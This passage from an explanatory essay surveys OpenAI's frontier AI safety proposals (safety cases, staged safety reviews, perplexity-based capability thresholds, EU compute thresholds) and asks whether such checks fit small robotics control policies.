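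OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) makes a more specific proposal, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

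By November, OpenAI had described a sequence of checks in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when the company knows least about how a model behaves, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

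Then, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers show they have enough safeguards before building past agreed capability thresholds. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it, and $N$ is the number of pieces. A model that always gives the right continuation a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a 1 in 5 chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. InfoCom reports that Pachocki admits the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the limits.

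These are checks on building and using AI systems, and few robotics laboratories work at the scale they are meant for. Perplexity doesn't apply to a control policy that outputs joint positions instead of text, and legal thresholds based on computing power wouldn't cover one either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the frontier models defined in Californian law and the general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act, which presumes such a risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Swift trained for 50 minutes on one workstation. Even at 30 trillion calculations a second, that is about $10^{17}$ calculations, a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold.

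A robotics laboratory could still follow the same order of checks, with the first run on a real machine taking the place of internal use. The team would need a reason to believe the policy was safe before switching on the motors. This check would mainly prevent accidents for a policy like the one on the H1-2. It could also serve the signatories' purpose if a general robot model were big enough to cross the legal threshold, and it would apply even if the company never published a paper.
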